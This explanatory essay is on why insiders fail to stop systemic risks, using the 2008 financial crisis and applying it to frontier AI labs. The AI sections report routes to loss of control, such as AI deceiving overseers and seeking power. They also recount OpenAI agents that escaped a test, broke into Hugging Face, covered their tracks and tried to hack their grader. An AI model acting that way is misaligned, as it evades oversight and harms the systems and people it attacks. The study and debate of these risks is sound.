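# Why insiders who understand a systemic risk often fail to prevent it

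## From seeing a danger to preventing it

Systemic risk is the risk that a failure in one part of a system spreads and brings down the whole, harming many people who did not cause it. Bank supervisors, central bankers, safety engineers and the heads of the companies that create such risks are closer to them than the public is, yet disasters still happen. In 2011 the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the US government's panel on the causes of the 2008 crash, concluded that the crisis was avoidable and that bankers and officials had ignored the warnings. Artificial intelligence now presents a similar puzzle, because the chief executives of leading companies publicly warn that the technology could cause a catastrophe but keep building it.

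### Systemic risk and its insiders

The usual definition of systemic risk comes from finance. Staff of the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board wrote *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009) for the G20 governments. The guidance defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption to financial services that arises from damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the real economy. A fall in share prices meets this definition if it weakens lenders so much that they cut credit to everyone else, but not if it only makes people poorer.

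Systemic risk involves an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. A bank has good reason to weigh its own risk against its own return, but much less reason to consider what its failure would do to other banks and their customers. So managers can handle their own firm's risks competently and still add to a danger that none of them is responsible for monitoring.

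The practitioner Darryll Hendricks defined systemic risk as the risk of a jump from one stable state to a much worse one, with feedback loops that make the jump hard to reverse. The Atlanta Fed's *What Is Systemic Risk Anyway* (2009) objected that this definition, as stated, had no economic content. That is a fair complaint from an economist, but the lack of economic content also lets the definition apply to industries other than banking. It cannot be used to predict which failures will spread.

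An insider is someone whose position gives them better information about a risk than the public has. Their position also determines what they can do about it, and that differs considerably among four kinds of insider.

An outside regulator works for the state, reads what firms must report, and can order changes within a mandate, meaning the tasks and powers that the law gives to the office. Brooksley Born, who warned about privately traded derivatives in the late 1990s while she ran the American futures regulator, was an insider of this kind. A central banker looks at the economy as a whole and can lend to banks in a panic. (The US Federal Reserve straddles the two roles, since it also supervises banks.)

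A safety official inside a company that creates a risk, such as a bank's chief risk officer or the head of an AI company's safety team, has the closest view of the danger but can often only advise. The chief executive can halt a product with one decision, but has no authority over other companies and usually gains from their own company's growth.

### How the 2008 crisis worked

The crisis began with American home loans. In *Subprime Mortgage Crisis*, the economist John Duca describes how lenders in the early and mid-2000s started to offer mortgages to people they would once have turned away for poor credit records or small down payments. The lenders pooled these "subprime" loans and sold investors securities, which are claims on the borrowers' monthly payments. Once they had sold the loans, the lenders had little reason to care whether the borrowers repaid them. Some of the securities absorbed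 the first losses so that the rest looked safe, and rating agencies, which took their fees from the financial firms, gave many of them top ratings.

Rising house prices hid the trouble for years, because borrowers who could not pay could sell the house at a gain or borrow more against its higher value. When prices peaked, borrowers could no longer do either. New Century, a large subprime lender, went bankrupt in April 2007. Money for new risky loans disappeared, demand for houses dropped, and prices fell further.

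Derivatives spread the losses to firms that had never lent to a homeowner. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, or on an event such as a default. Two parties can trade one privately ("over the counter") instead of through an exchange, and an American law of 2000 barred federal and state governments from regulating that private trade. The important type here was the credit default swap, which works much like insurance. The buyer pays a fee, and the seller pays out if a security defaults. The insurance group AIG sold swaps in enormous volume without initial collateral, capital reserves or hedges, according to the commission's findings printed in Insurance Journal (2011). Other firms created securities that were bets on existing mortgage securities, so one bad pool of loans could produce losses several times over.

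The last ingredient was short-term funding. Investment banks held assets that would take years to pay off and financed them with loans they had to renew every night. In a "repo", the most common form, the bank hands over securities as collateral and receives slightly less than their value in cash. Lenders call the gap a haircut. With a haircut of 5%, securities worth $100 raise $95. If nervous lenders raise the haircut to 20%, the same securities raise $80, and the bank must find $15 by morning. It sells securities, their price drops, every other holder of similar securities looks weaker, and lenders raise haircuts again.

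The spiral could bankrupt firms because they had so little capital. A firm with $3 of its own money behind every $100 of assets is insolvent once those assets lose more than 3% of their value. The spiral nearly destroyed the investment bank Bear Stearns in March 2008. In September, Lehman Brothers failed and the government rescued AIG. By April 2009, more than $182 billion of federal support had been made available to AIG, according to the GAO (2009), which audits the US government for Congress.

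In *Some Reflections on the Crisis and the Policy Response* (2012), Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the financial crisis, separates the crisis's trigger from the vulnerabilities in the financial system. He points out that subprime loans outstanding in 2007 came to well under $1 trillion by the figures of the time, and that world stock markets sometimes lose more in a day than those loans lost in the whole crisis. The fall of dot-com shares a few years earlier had wiped out more than $8 trillion of paper wealth but led only to a mild recession. Bernanke argues that the dot-com losses did less damage because many kinds of investor shared them, while the mortgage losses were concentrated in a few heavily indebted firms at the centre of the system. If he is right, an official could have known about every bad loan in America and still not have foreseen the crisis.

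Officials seem to have been watching mostly size instead, judging by a survey of 27 central banks in the background paper to the IMF, BIS and FSB guidance. Nearly all of them put the size of banks first when asked what made an institution systemically important before the crisis. When asked about the period since, more of them named connections between firms, debt, or short-term funding of long-term assets. They gave both answers in 2009, so the ranking for the period before the crisis relies on memory.

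Some commissioners did not accept the commission's account. Peter Wallison blamed decades of government policy to widen home ownership, and PropertyCasualty360 (2011) reported that he denied the inquiry had found evidence that default swaps were a significant cause. The AIG rescue is evidence against him, but it is not decisive because it shows only what officials feared would happen without it. Hennessey (2011), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Keith Hennessey*, asked a harder question: if the financial industry's influence in Washington was an essential cause, why did similar firms fail in Britain, Germany, Iceland and seven other European countries? Any explanation of why insiders failed must also apply in those countries.

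### Frontier labs and the two outcomes their leaders fear

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A model acquires its behaviour during training on large amounts of data, rather than from engineers writing it line by line, so the lab finds out what the model can do largely by testing it. The people who run and read those tests are therefore insiders.

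The leaders of AI labs most fear that "bad actors" will use the technology and that people will lose control of it. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, named both fears in a 2026 BBC interview that MyJoyOnline reprinted.

Loss of control means AI systems acting against their developers' wishes in ways that people cannot stop. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes several routes to it. A system may pursue a badly specified objective to an extreme, its goals may drift over time, it may seek power because power helps with almost any goal, and it may deceive the people who check on it. ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI and should you be worried?* (2026) recounts a small-scale example in which OpenAI's models escaped a closed test environment, after which about 700 AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging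 Face, and tried to cover their tracks. Testers had deliberately removed safeguards. The analysts ABC interviewed disagreed sharply about large-scale loss of control. Some called it likely without adequate safeguards, and others called it far-fetched.

Catastrophic misuse means that a person or group uses a model to do harm on a huge scale. Almost every AI leader privately names an engineered pathogen as the biggest worry, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* in July 2026. Axios also cites a survey in which 272 researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from AI's dangerous capabilities by 2030 at 12%, even with efforts to reduce the risk. The survey defined a catastrophe as either more than a million deaths or $100 billion of damage. The damage threshold is much lower than the death threshold, and is less than the support that Washington made available to AIG alone.

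Both outcomes fit the definition of systemic risk because both could spread. In arguing for regulation modeled on aviation, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which can kill many people if designed or operated badly. The comparison supports the need for testing but leaves out contagion, since a pathogen passes from person to person, whereas one plane crash does not bring down other planes.

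### Six steps and their arithmetic

To prevent a disaster, an insider must notice the danger, believe it, tell others, have the power to act, use that power, and get others to comply. For a central banker in 2005, this meant noticing that lenders had stopped checking incomes, believing that this threatened more than a few careless firms, and telling her colleagues. Her institution then needed the authority to set lending standards and had to use it, and lenders had to obey instead of moving the business to where the rules did not apply. If any step failed, the public would be about as exposed as if she had noticed nothing.

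Other writers divide the process into fewer steps. In a 2003 article that CBS News' *Sense and Reliability* summarises, Michael Watkins and Max Bazerman list three: recognise the threat, prioritise it, and mobilise resources against it. In *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) ask why governments ignore some warnings of war, disbelieve others, and accept still others without acting.

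The longer chain is useful because it separates having power from using it, and accounts of the 2008 financial crisis differ on that point. Bernanke stresses that no American agency had the mandate or sufficient authority to limit risks to the system as a whole, though he concedes that regulators made too little use of the powers they did have. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission emphasised those unused powers, finding that regulators had ample power in many areas and chose not to use it. It found the same failure to act inside companies such as the mortgage lender Countrywide, where executives kept lending even though they recognised that many of their loans could have "catastrophic consequences".

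Suppose that each step succeeds 80% of the time and that the steps are independent, so that success at one makes success at another neither likelier nor less likely. The chance of getting through all six is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26.

If prevention requires six independent steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, all six succeed only 26% of the time (0.8⁶). Making one step certain, say by protecting everyone who speaks up, raises that only to 33% (0.8⁵). For prevention to succeed half the time, each of the six steps would have to succeed 89% of the time.

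The 80% is only an illustration, and the result changes when the steps are uneven. If five steps succeed 95% of the time and one succeeds 20% of the time, prevention succeeds 15% of the time. Raising one of the 95% steps to 100% adds about a percentage point, while raising the 20% step to 80% lifts the total to 62%. A reformer therefore needs to know which step is weakest before choosing a remedy.

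The number of insiders also matters. If five people each independently have the original 26% chance of success, and any one of them could prevent the disaster alone, the chance of preventing it is 78%. If all five must succeed, because five rival companies each have to hold back, the chance is about one in 800. Hassabis was referring to the second situation when an interviewer asked whether he could slow the technology down and he replied that his firm was "only one player in the ecosystem".

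Real steps are not independent, and this can greatly change the chance of prevention. With every step still at 80%, the chance could be as high as 80% if the same cases defeat all six steps. It could also be zero if the failures are spread so that every case fails at least one step, which is possible because six failure rates of 20% add up to more than 100%.

Problems at a later step can weaken an earlier one. Bernanke notes that gaps in legal authority also cut off information, since firms outside the regulators' reach did not have to report their positions. The lack of power at the fourth step therefore weakened the first. Similarly, an official who expects nobody to comply has less reason to speak. Steps can also conflict, as when an employee completes the third step by speaking up but loses their job, which makes the fourth harder. Insiders also share blind spots, and having more of them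 helps little when they all make the same mistake. Before 2008, many relied on the same credit ratings and the same belief that markets would correct themselves.

The common explanations of why insiders fail each do their main damage at a particular step:

- Notice: warnings lose force as they pass up through an organisation.
- Believe: ideology gets in the way, and so does motivated belief, which people hold partly because it is comfortable or profitable. Groups also slide into what the sociologist Diane Vaughan named the normalisation of deviance, coming to accept, bit by bit, signals that they once treated as dangerous.
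- Say so: a false alarm can ruin a reputation, and a true one can cost a job.
- Hold the power: the mandate is too narrow, or the insider has resigned and given up whatever influence the post carried.
- Use it: role conflict gives one person duties that demand opposite actions, such as growing a company and restraining it. Under regulatory capture, overseers come to serve the industry they oversee, or to think like it.
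- Have others comply: a firm that holds back loses ground to competitors that do not.

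## How much the insiders of 2008 actually knew

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission believed that many insiders had seen the crash coming, and wrote that alarm bells had been "clanging inside financial institutions". If so, the failure came after insiders had recognized the risk, when they had to speak or act. But the commission wrote in 2011, and people who know how something ended are poor judges of how predictable it was.

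The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, with four ways it might have ended, and asked how likely each ending had been. He told one group nothing more and told each of the other groups that a different ending was the true one, so most of those groups were misinformed. People who were told nothing more put the chance of a British victory at about a third, while people who were told that the British had won put it at more than half. In later experiments, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the ending, or to guess what others without that knowledge had answered, and they still gave the ending they had been told too high a probability.

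An investigator who knows that mortgages brought down Lehman Brothers reads a 2005 memo about careless lending differently from the official who received it along with fifty others. Hindsight also distorts bankers' own memories. What people said and did before they knew the outcome is better evidence, and researchers have found two good records of it: the transcripts of the Federal Reserve's meetings and the deeds to bankers' houses.

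### Inside the Federal Reserve's meetings

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, meets eight times a year and releases full transcripts five years later. About 500 economists and 2,500 supervisory staff supported its members. *What Were They Thinking* (Golub, Kaya and Reay, 2015) counted how often certain words came up in the meetings from 2003 to 2007. Words related to inflation usually appeared hundreds of times in a meeting. Subprime mortgages hardly came up before 2007, nor did credit default swaps or collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which pool the riskier slices of mortgage securities and divide the pool into new slices.

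The Fed published little about subprime lending before 2007. In the early 2000s it put out around 1,200 documents a year, but from 2002 to 2004 only two to four a year touched on subprime loans or the securities made from them. That number rose to between five and seven in 2005 and 2006. In 2007 the Fed published over 40 documents on subprime lending, not counting those on the securities.

Officials also seem to have forgotten a similar earlier crisis. In 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed after making huge bets on derivatives with borrowed money, and the Fed arranged for private banks to rescue it. One governor, Laurence Meyer, told the committee that the episode was important to study, but between 1999 and 2006 the fund was mentioned in the committee's meetings only twice, both times in passing. Golub and colleagues found mentions of it in 12 of the 14,253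 Fed documents from 1998 to 2008.

These counts are weakened by hindsight, because the researchers chose the words after the crisis had made them important. A fairer baseline would include dangers that officials discussed in 2005 but that never materialized. The three researchers acknowledge that a committee that sets interest rates will naturally talk about inflation, but add that the Fed was also responsible for financial stability.

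The low counts also do not show that the committee was unaware of the risks. In June 2005 it heard five staff briefings on housing. Joshua Gallin, a staff economist, warned that houses might be overvalued by as much as 20%, while Richard Peach of the New York Fed thought that solid fundamentals could explain the prices. Jack Guynn, president of the Atlanta Fed, reported that his supervisors considered parts of Florida "an accident waiting to happen". Governor Susan Bies noted that adjustable-rate mortgages had gone from 16% to 50% of new loans in a year. She also recognised that it was hard for supervisors to fault a bank for a risky loan when the bank had already sold the risk to someone else. Governor Mark Olson wondered whether the investors buying mortgage securities would be the last to recognise what they held.

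People with votes on the committee described a good part of the crisis two years before it happened. Yet the president of the Chicago Fed called the briefings comforting, and by the end of the second day Bies herself was "not overly concerned", because banks had record profits and capital.

She raised the subject again in December 2006, warning that private mortgage securities carried more risk than investors had been focusing on. Several colleagues replied that housing and car-making could slump while the rest of the economy did well. Ben Bernanke, by then chairman, put the weak part at about 15% of the economy. Macroeconomists normally weigh a sector by its share of output, but this misses the concentration of losses in heavily indebted firms, which Bernanke later blamed for the crash.

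*Seeing Like the Fed* (Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz, 2017) attributes the Federal Reserve committee's failure to anticipate the crisis mainly to its reliance on macroeconomic theory. Members used the theory to decide which facts belonged together. It had a place for house prices and consumer spending, but no obvious place for a chain that ran from foreclosures through securities to the funding of investment banks. The paper also reports that members tended to read uncomfortable facts in a favourable light and to treat odd ones as normal, a habit sociologists call positive asymmetry.

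The working paper *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008* combines close reading with topic modelling, a statistical procedure that groups words that tend to occur together into topics and estimates how much of a text belongs to each. In the transcripts from 2000 to 2008, macroeconomics dominated throughout, and the separate parts of the crisis fell into separate topics. Some of that separation may come from the agenda, since a meeting that takes its briefings one by one will produce separate topics whatever its members are thinking. But remarks in the meetings support the paper's account. In September 2007 the Fed's research director, David Stockton, said that much of what had happened in the markets "doesn't even directly feed into our models", a comment Golub and his co-authors quote in their VoxEU summary. They also found that speakers mentioned the Fed's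 own bank supervision division just eight times from 1996 to 2007.

An early summary of the research, *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014), describes "surprisingly little recognition" of a serious crisis as late as December 2007, and the working paper extends that finding past the fall of Lehman in September 2008. The transcript of the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on December 11, 2007* is more mixed. William Dudley, who ran the Fed's trading operations in New York, opened with a briefing that connected most of the problems behind the crisis. He said that defaults had spread from subprime to ordinary mortgages. He also said that the highest-rated CDO slices were safe only while losses stayed low and did not all come at once, and that neither condition still held for many recent deals.

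Dudley cited a study by the bank UBS to show how steeply the value of CDOs could fall. If about 11% of the money in subprime loans was lost, the top slices of most CDOs would lose almost nothing. If losses were one and a half times as high, the top slices of CDOs built from riskier assets would lose about half their value. He then traced the spread of the damage to banks, bond insurers and the mortgage giants Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

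So at least the members who were listening closely had heard the connected account. Dudley then offered four points of "modest reassurance", which fits positive asymmetry rather well. One was that investors now knew more, so fear was diminishing and a crisis was less likely to come from this source. At the same meeting Bernanke said that he did not expect insolvency or near insolvency at any major institution, according to the Inquirer's *Transcripts show Fed underestimated crisis in 2007*. Bear Stearns needed rescuing three months later. The Inquirer also notes that Stockton's forecasts were close to those of most private economists, so the Fed's inside information had given it little advantage.

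Some members did better as events went on. Equitable Growth's *Reading the Federal Reserve's 2008 Meeting Transcripts* counts five people who broadly understood the situation, including Dudley and Janet Yellen, then president of the San Francisco Fed.

### What mortgage managers did with their own houses

Officials may hold back their views in a recorded meeting, and bankers had a financial interest in appearing confident. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) avoided these problems by examining what people in the mortgage business did with their own homes. A house is usually a large part of a family's wealth, and overpaying for one brings no professional reward. A manager who privately expected a crash should have sold, or at least delayed buying a second home.

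The researchers drew their sample from the registration list for the industry's main conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006. They picked 400 mid-level managers who bought, sold or priced mortgage securities, giving extra weight to firms such as Lehman, AIG and Countrywide. They left out chief executives because mid-level managers worked with the loans directly.

The study compared the 400 managers with two groups that had no special knowledge of housing. The first was 400 stock analysts who covered large companies other than homebuilders. Analysts worked for similar firms and also had good years during the boom, so a difference between them and the managers could not simply reflect Wall Street pay. The second was 400 lawyers who did not practice property law and who were similar in age to the managers and worked in the same places. Public records identified nearly every home that these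 1,200 people had owned between 2000 and 2010.

The managers did not sell early. In 2005 they sold off about 2 homes per 100 homeowners, compared with 4 for the analysts and 6 for the lawyers. They did not hold back from buying either. The table counts second-home purchases and moves to more expensive homes, which are better evidence of beliefs than first-home purchases because people tend to buy a first home when they marry or have children.

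| Year | Mortgage managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

*Second-home purchases and moves to a dearer home, per 100 homeowners. Source: Cheng and colleagues.*

After adjustment for age and for already owning several homes, the gap in home buying between the managers and the analysts was statistically significant in 2005 but not in 2004 or 2006. The gap between the managers and the lawyers was not significant in any of the three years. Relative to the analysts, the managers were keener to buy in Southern California than around New York, although the bubble was much bigger in California. Over the whole decade, buying and selling homes left the managers 2.7 percentage points further behind what they would have earned by keeping their original homes than it left the analysts.

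Cheng and colleagues checked several reasons a well-informed manager might still have bought a home. The managers' typical loan was about 80% of the price, much like everyone else's, whereas a manager who expected a crash might have borrowed more so that the lender would bear the loss. Their average purchase rose from 3.2 to 3.4 times income during the boom, whereas a manager who knew his bonuses would not last might have bought modestly for his income. Managers did sell somewhat more than analysts in 2007 and 2008, but the extra sales came mainly from people who had lost their jobs.

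The researchers could not see the managers' other investments, so a few may have bet against housing elsewhere. The results are also averages, and a sceptic who left the business in 2005 would not have been at a conference in 2006. Most importantly, the managers were well-paid people buying good houses, so their purchases reveal little about what they thought of subprime loans. In Tuck School of Business' *What the Bankers Knew*, Cheng allows that bankers may have known about trouble in subprime securities and still missed the wider collapse. A trader could believe that a particular pool of loans was bad and still consider his own home a safe investment. That would reconcile Cheng's results with the e-mails, uncovered in lawsuits, in which people who put CDOs together called the products garbage.

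### White and Borio

The best-known exceptions worked at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, which serves the world's central banks. In August 2003 its chief economist, William White, and Claudio Borio, a senior researcher, presented *Whither Monetary and Financial Stability?* at Jackson Hole, the annual gathering of central bankers in Wyoming. Raghuram Rajan gave a related warning there two years later.

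White and Borio argued that success against inflation had created a new problem. When people trust a central bank to keep prices stable, an unsustainable boom may show up in credit and asset prices long before it affects consumer prices. A central bank that watches inflation sees no reason to raise rates, so borrowing continues, and rising asset values make the borrowers look sound. When asset prices fall, lenders all pull back at once. They wanted bank supervisors to watch the system as a whole, and central banks to be ready to raise rates against a credit boom even while inflation was low.

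Borio and White had the mechanism largely right. Borio had gone further in 2002, when he and his colleague Philip Lowe found that credit and asset prices had often both risen well above trend before past banking crises, which could serve as a warning one to three years ahead. But the 2003 paper gave no date for a crash and did not identify American subprime loans, CDOs or overnight funding as the weak points. White returned to the argument in 2006 in *Is Price Stability Enough?*, and in June 2007 the annual report of the Bank for International Settlements noted that almost nobody had foreseen the Great Depression. The money markets seized up that August, four years after the Jackson Hole paper.

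White and Borio relied mainly on published statistics about credit and prices. The mortgage managers had far better information about individual loans, yet they bought second homes. This is probably the strongest evidence that how people interpreted the facts mattered more than which facts they had. However, White and Borio are only two people, and they were singled out after they turned out to be right.

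### The alarms nobody remembers

After the crisis, journalists looked for people who had predicted it and found some, but people who predict crises that never come get no such attention. In the mid-2000s, many people feared that foreigners would stop financing America's trade deficit and the dollar would collapse. Instead, investors bought dollars in the panic of 2008, and the dollar rose.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can distort the record. Suppose a serious crisis begins in 40 of every 1,000 years, counting each country's years separately. A good forecaster warns of 80% of those crises, but also gives a warning in 15% of the 960 quiet years. That makes 32 correct warnings and 144 false ones, so a crisis follows only 18% of her warnings. A historian who starts from the crises will find the 32 correct warnings and conclude that officials ignored an excellent forecaster, even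 though the officials also heard the 144 false ones.

Acting could still have been right. If acting always worked, responding to every alarm would be worthwhile as long as preventing a crisis was worth more than 5.5 times the cost of a response (176 divided by 32). Against a crash like that of 2008, a modest rise in bank capital would easily meet that condition, but raising interest rates enough to cause a deep recession might not. So an official who heard White and Borio in 2003 and did nothing was not necessarily foolish, but he needed a reason to reject the cheap precautions as well as the expensive ones.

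### The certainty trough

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that officials who used a missile's accuracy figures and were committed to the programme had fewer doubts than the engineers who produced the figures. The engineers knew how much the figures depended on test conditions and assumptions. Outsiders who distrusted the programme or favoured a rival weapon had the most doubts. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, because a graph of uncertainty against distance from the makers dips in the middle. He meant the graph only as a rough sketch.

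Parts of 2008 match the sketch. The rude e-mails came from people who put CDOs together. Joseph Cassano, whose division of AIG sold insurance on such products, told investors in August 2007 that he could hardly imagine "losing $1" on any of them. (Lawyers chose the e-mails to win cases, so they are no guide to how common the doubts were.)

In Cheng's data, managers who issued mortgage securities did about 6 percentage points worse with their own homes than managers who invested in them. This appears to point the other way, but issuers took their house-price forecasts from others, which put them in the trough for the number that mattered most.

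### Who knew, who held pieces and who did not know

Few insiders fully understood the risk. White and Borio understood the mechanism by 2003, but not when or where a crisis would start. Dudley understood most of the causal chain by December 2007, which was too late to stop the bad loans but nine months before Lehman failed. It is still unclear why such insiders' knowledge led to so little action.

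A larger group of insiders each knew part of the problem. Bies knew about the loans and doubted the securities, Guynn's supervisors knew about Florida, and Edward Gramlich, another governor, knew about foreclosures in poor neighbourhoods. Executives at Countrywide knew that many of their own loans could end in catastrophe. Each part was alarming, but the people who knew about it could reasonably expect the damage to stay local, and most of them did.

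Other insiders did not know about the risk and, judging by their own houses, the average mortgage manager was one of them. Greed alone does not explain their behavior, because they lost their own money. Whistleblower protections would not have helped either, because these insiders knew of nothing to report.

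## What the leaders of frontier labs say they fear, and whether they mean it

The heads of the frontier labs publish their fears, whereas most bankers who had doubts before 2008 kept them private. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have all signed a warning about the risk of human extinction from AI. Many people conclude that they cannot mean it, because all three have gone on building the technology.

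### The early record

Amodei's record goes back furthest, to 27 October 2013, when he took part in a debate about strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had long warned that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) could destroy humanity. The blogger Scott Alexander cites the 62-page record of that debate in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) and notes that Amodei did not work in technology at the time. People also debate risks they consider remote, so the document is better evidence of how early he thought about the danger than of how likely he believed it was.

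By July 2017 Amodei was one of two people on OpenAI's safety team. He said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and that he hoped they could learn to cooperate. The same year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed to OpenAI's executives a coalition of labs that would eventually work with an international body modelled on NATO. In a New Yorker article that Alexander quotes, Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

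Altman's warnings also predate his company, by about ten months. In February 2015, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In March he published a second post asking governments to regulate it. He and others launched OpenAI that December.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed it. The sentence contains no probability, date or promise, so someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could sign it honestly. An open letter two months earlier had called for a specific action, a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Elon Musk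 signed that letter, then announced his own AI company, xAI, in July.

### Amodei's essays of 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026, Amodei compares powerful AI to 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing in one country in about 2027. This "country of geniuses" might turn on humanity, do destructive work for terrorists, or help a dictator or a company seize power. Even a peaceful one could cause mass unemployment, or change the world so fast that other problems followed.

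Amodei rejected the argument that AI will inevitably, or even probably, seek power over people. But he called misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, "a real risk with a measurable probability". He thought humanity's odds were good. He wanted only limited rules for now, and wrote that much stronger action would require stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger.

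By September he thought he had such evidence. On the 12th, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for pacing, which means slowing the improvement of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. The first of his two reasons was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. He wrote that this had made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and that it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems.

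His second reason was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

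Only part of this was new. In January he had written that AI was substantially speeding up Anthropic's research and might be building its successors by itself within a year or two. By September the process was moving faster than he had expected, and he could point to a real case of agents out of control.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each lab admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside it with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once, without waiting for its rivals.
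2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise stand in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

The second and third steps closely resemble Hedley's 2017 proposal. Amodei also explained that he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, so researchers would have had nothing useful to study during the extra time. He now thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

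Three rivals endorsed Amodei's essay the day he published it. Amodei published at 10 a.m. Eastern time, Musk replied an hour later, Altman at 12.30 and Hassabis at 7 p.m., according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Altman said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks and would also admit independent evaluators, according to Day (2026), in *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*. Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. Altman later added that progress would still be rapid, only slower than it could be, and that pacing would be "well worth this cost", as ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports.

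Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that train these models, disagreed. He and Amodei spoke one after the other on 15 September at Dreamforce, a software conference in San Francisco. According to Jeong Seung-pil (2026) in iNews24, Huang said that safety comes first, but that it is an engineering problem and companies need not give up speed to achieve it. He argued that developers can manage the risks with good enough test environments, and can decline to release a product they have not shown to be safe. He saw no need for new laws because he thought the market already imposed discipline.

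Three days later Huang told CBS News that the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 was 0%, and that the industry should go as fast as it could. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, contrasts this with Huang's earlier remark that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. Huang's engineering argument also overlooks the danger before release, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test.

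In November, Amodei outlined possible legislation based on five principles and defined his position more narrowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that careful developers can make it safe. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to doubt that last point. This was consistent with his September essay, which had already ruled out a halt, although some readers had mistaken that essay for a promise to stop.

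### Three reasons to disbelieve them

The simplest sceptical reading is that the warnings serve as advertising, since a system that might take over the internet could presumably also do routine office work. Their timing can look convenient too. Anthropic filed a draft for a stock market listing in early June 2026, and The Decoder mentions the filing in an article about another essay by Amodei on AI's dangers, in a week when the company also released a new model. According to Dave Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Anthropic was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion by September.

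Other sceptics think the warnings distract from harms AI already causes. Newspapers have limited room, so a story about extinction takes the place of one about plagiarism or data centres' water use. The distraction could help a company because artists can sue it now for copying their work, but nobody can sue over a catastrophe predicted for 2030. The warnings also make the company look concerned about the future when people might otherwise focus on what it is accused of.

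The most popular explanation is regulatory capture, in this case through rules that shut out rivals. Much of the cost of testing and audits is the same whatever a company's size. A hypothetical annual bill of $20 million would take 0.1% of revenue at a firm that brings in $20 billion, but all of it at a firm that brings in $20 million. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Amodei called in July for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips. The testing would burden small companies most, and the chip controls would hold back Chinese ones. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is already consolidating the industry. On 12 September David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just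 another bid for regulatory capture".

This reading does not require anyone to lie. Karpf believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes. But he objects that every one of Amodei's proposals benefits Anthropic, which already does much of what the rules would require, and he expects Amodei to revise the proposals when they get in the company's way. Amodei angrily denied wanting to control the industry in a 2025 interview that Fortune (2025) describes, and he traces his urgency to his father's death, but a denial is as easy to make as a warning.

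People who tell the capture story also have interests. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders who want AI left unregulated have heavily promoted the claim that safety fears are a "psyop", but concedes that well-funded groups also promote the fears. Neither side can therefore settle the question by pointing to the other's motives alone.

### Alexander's replies

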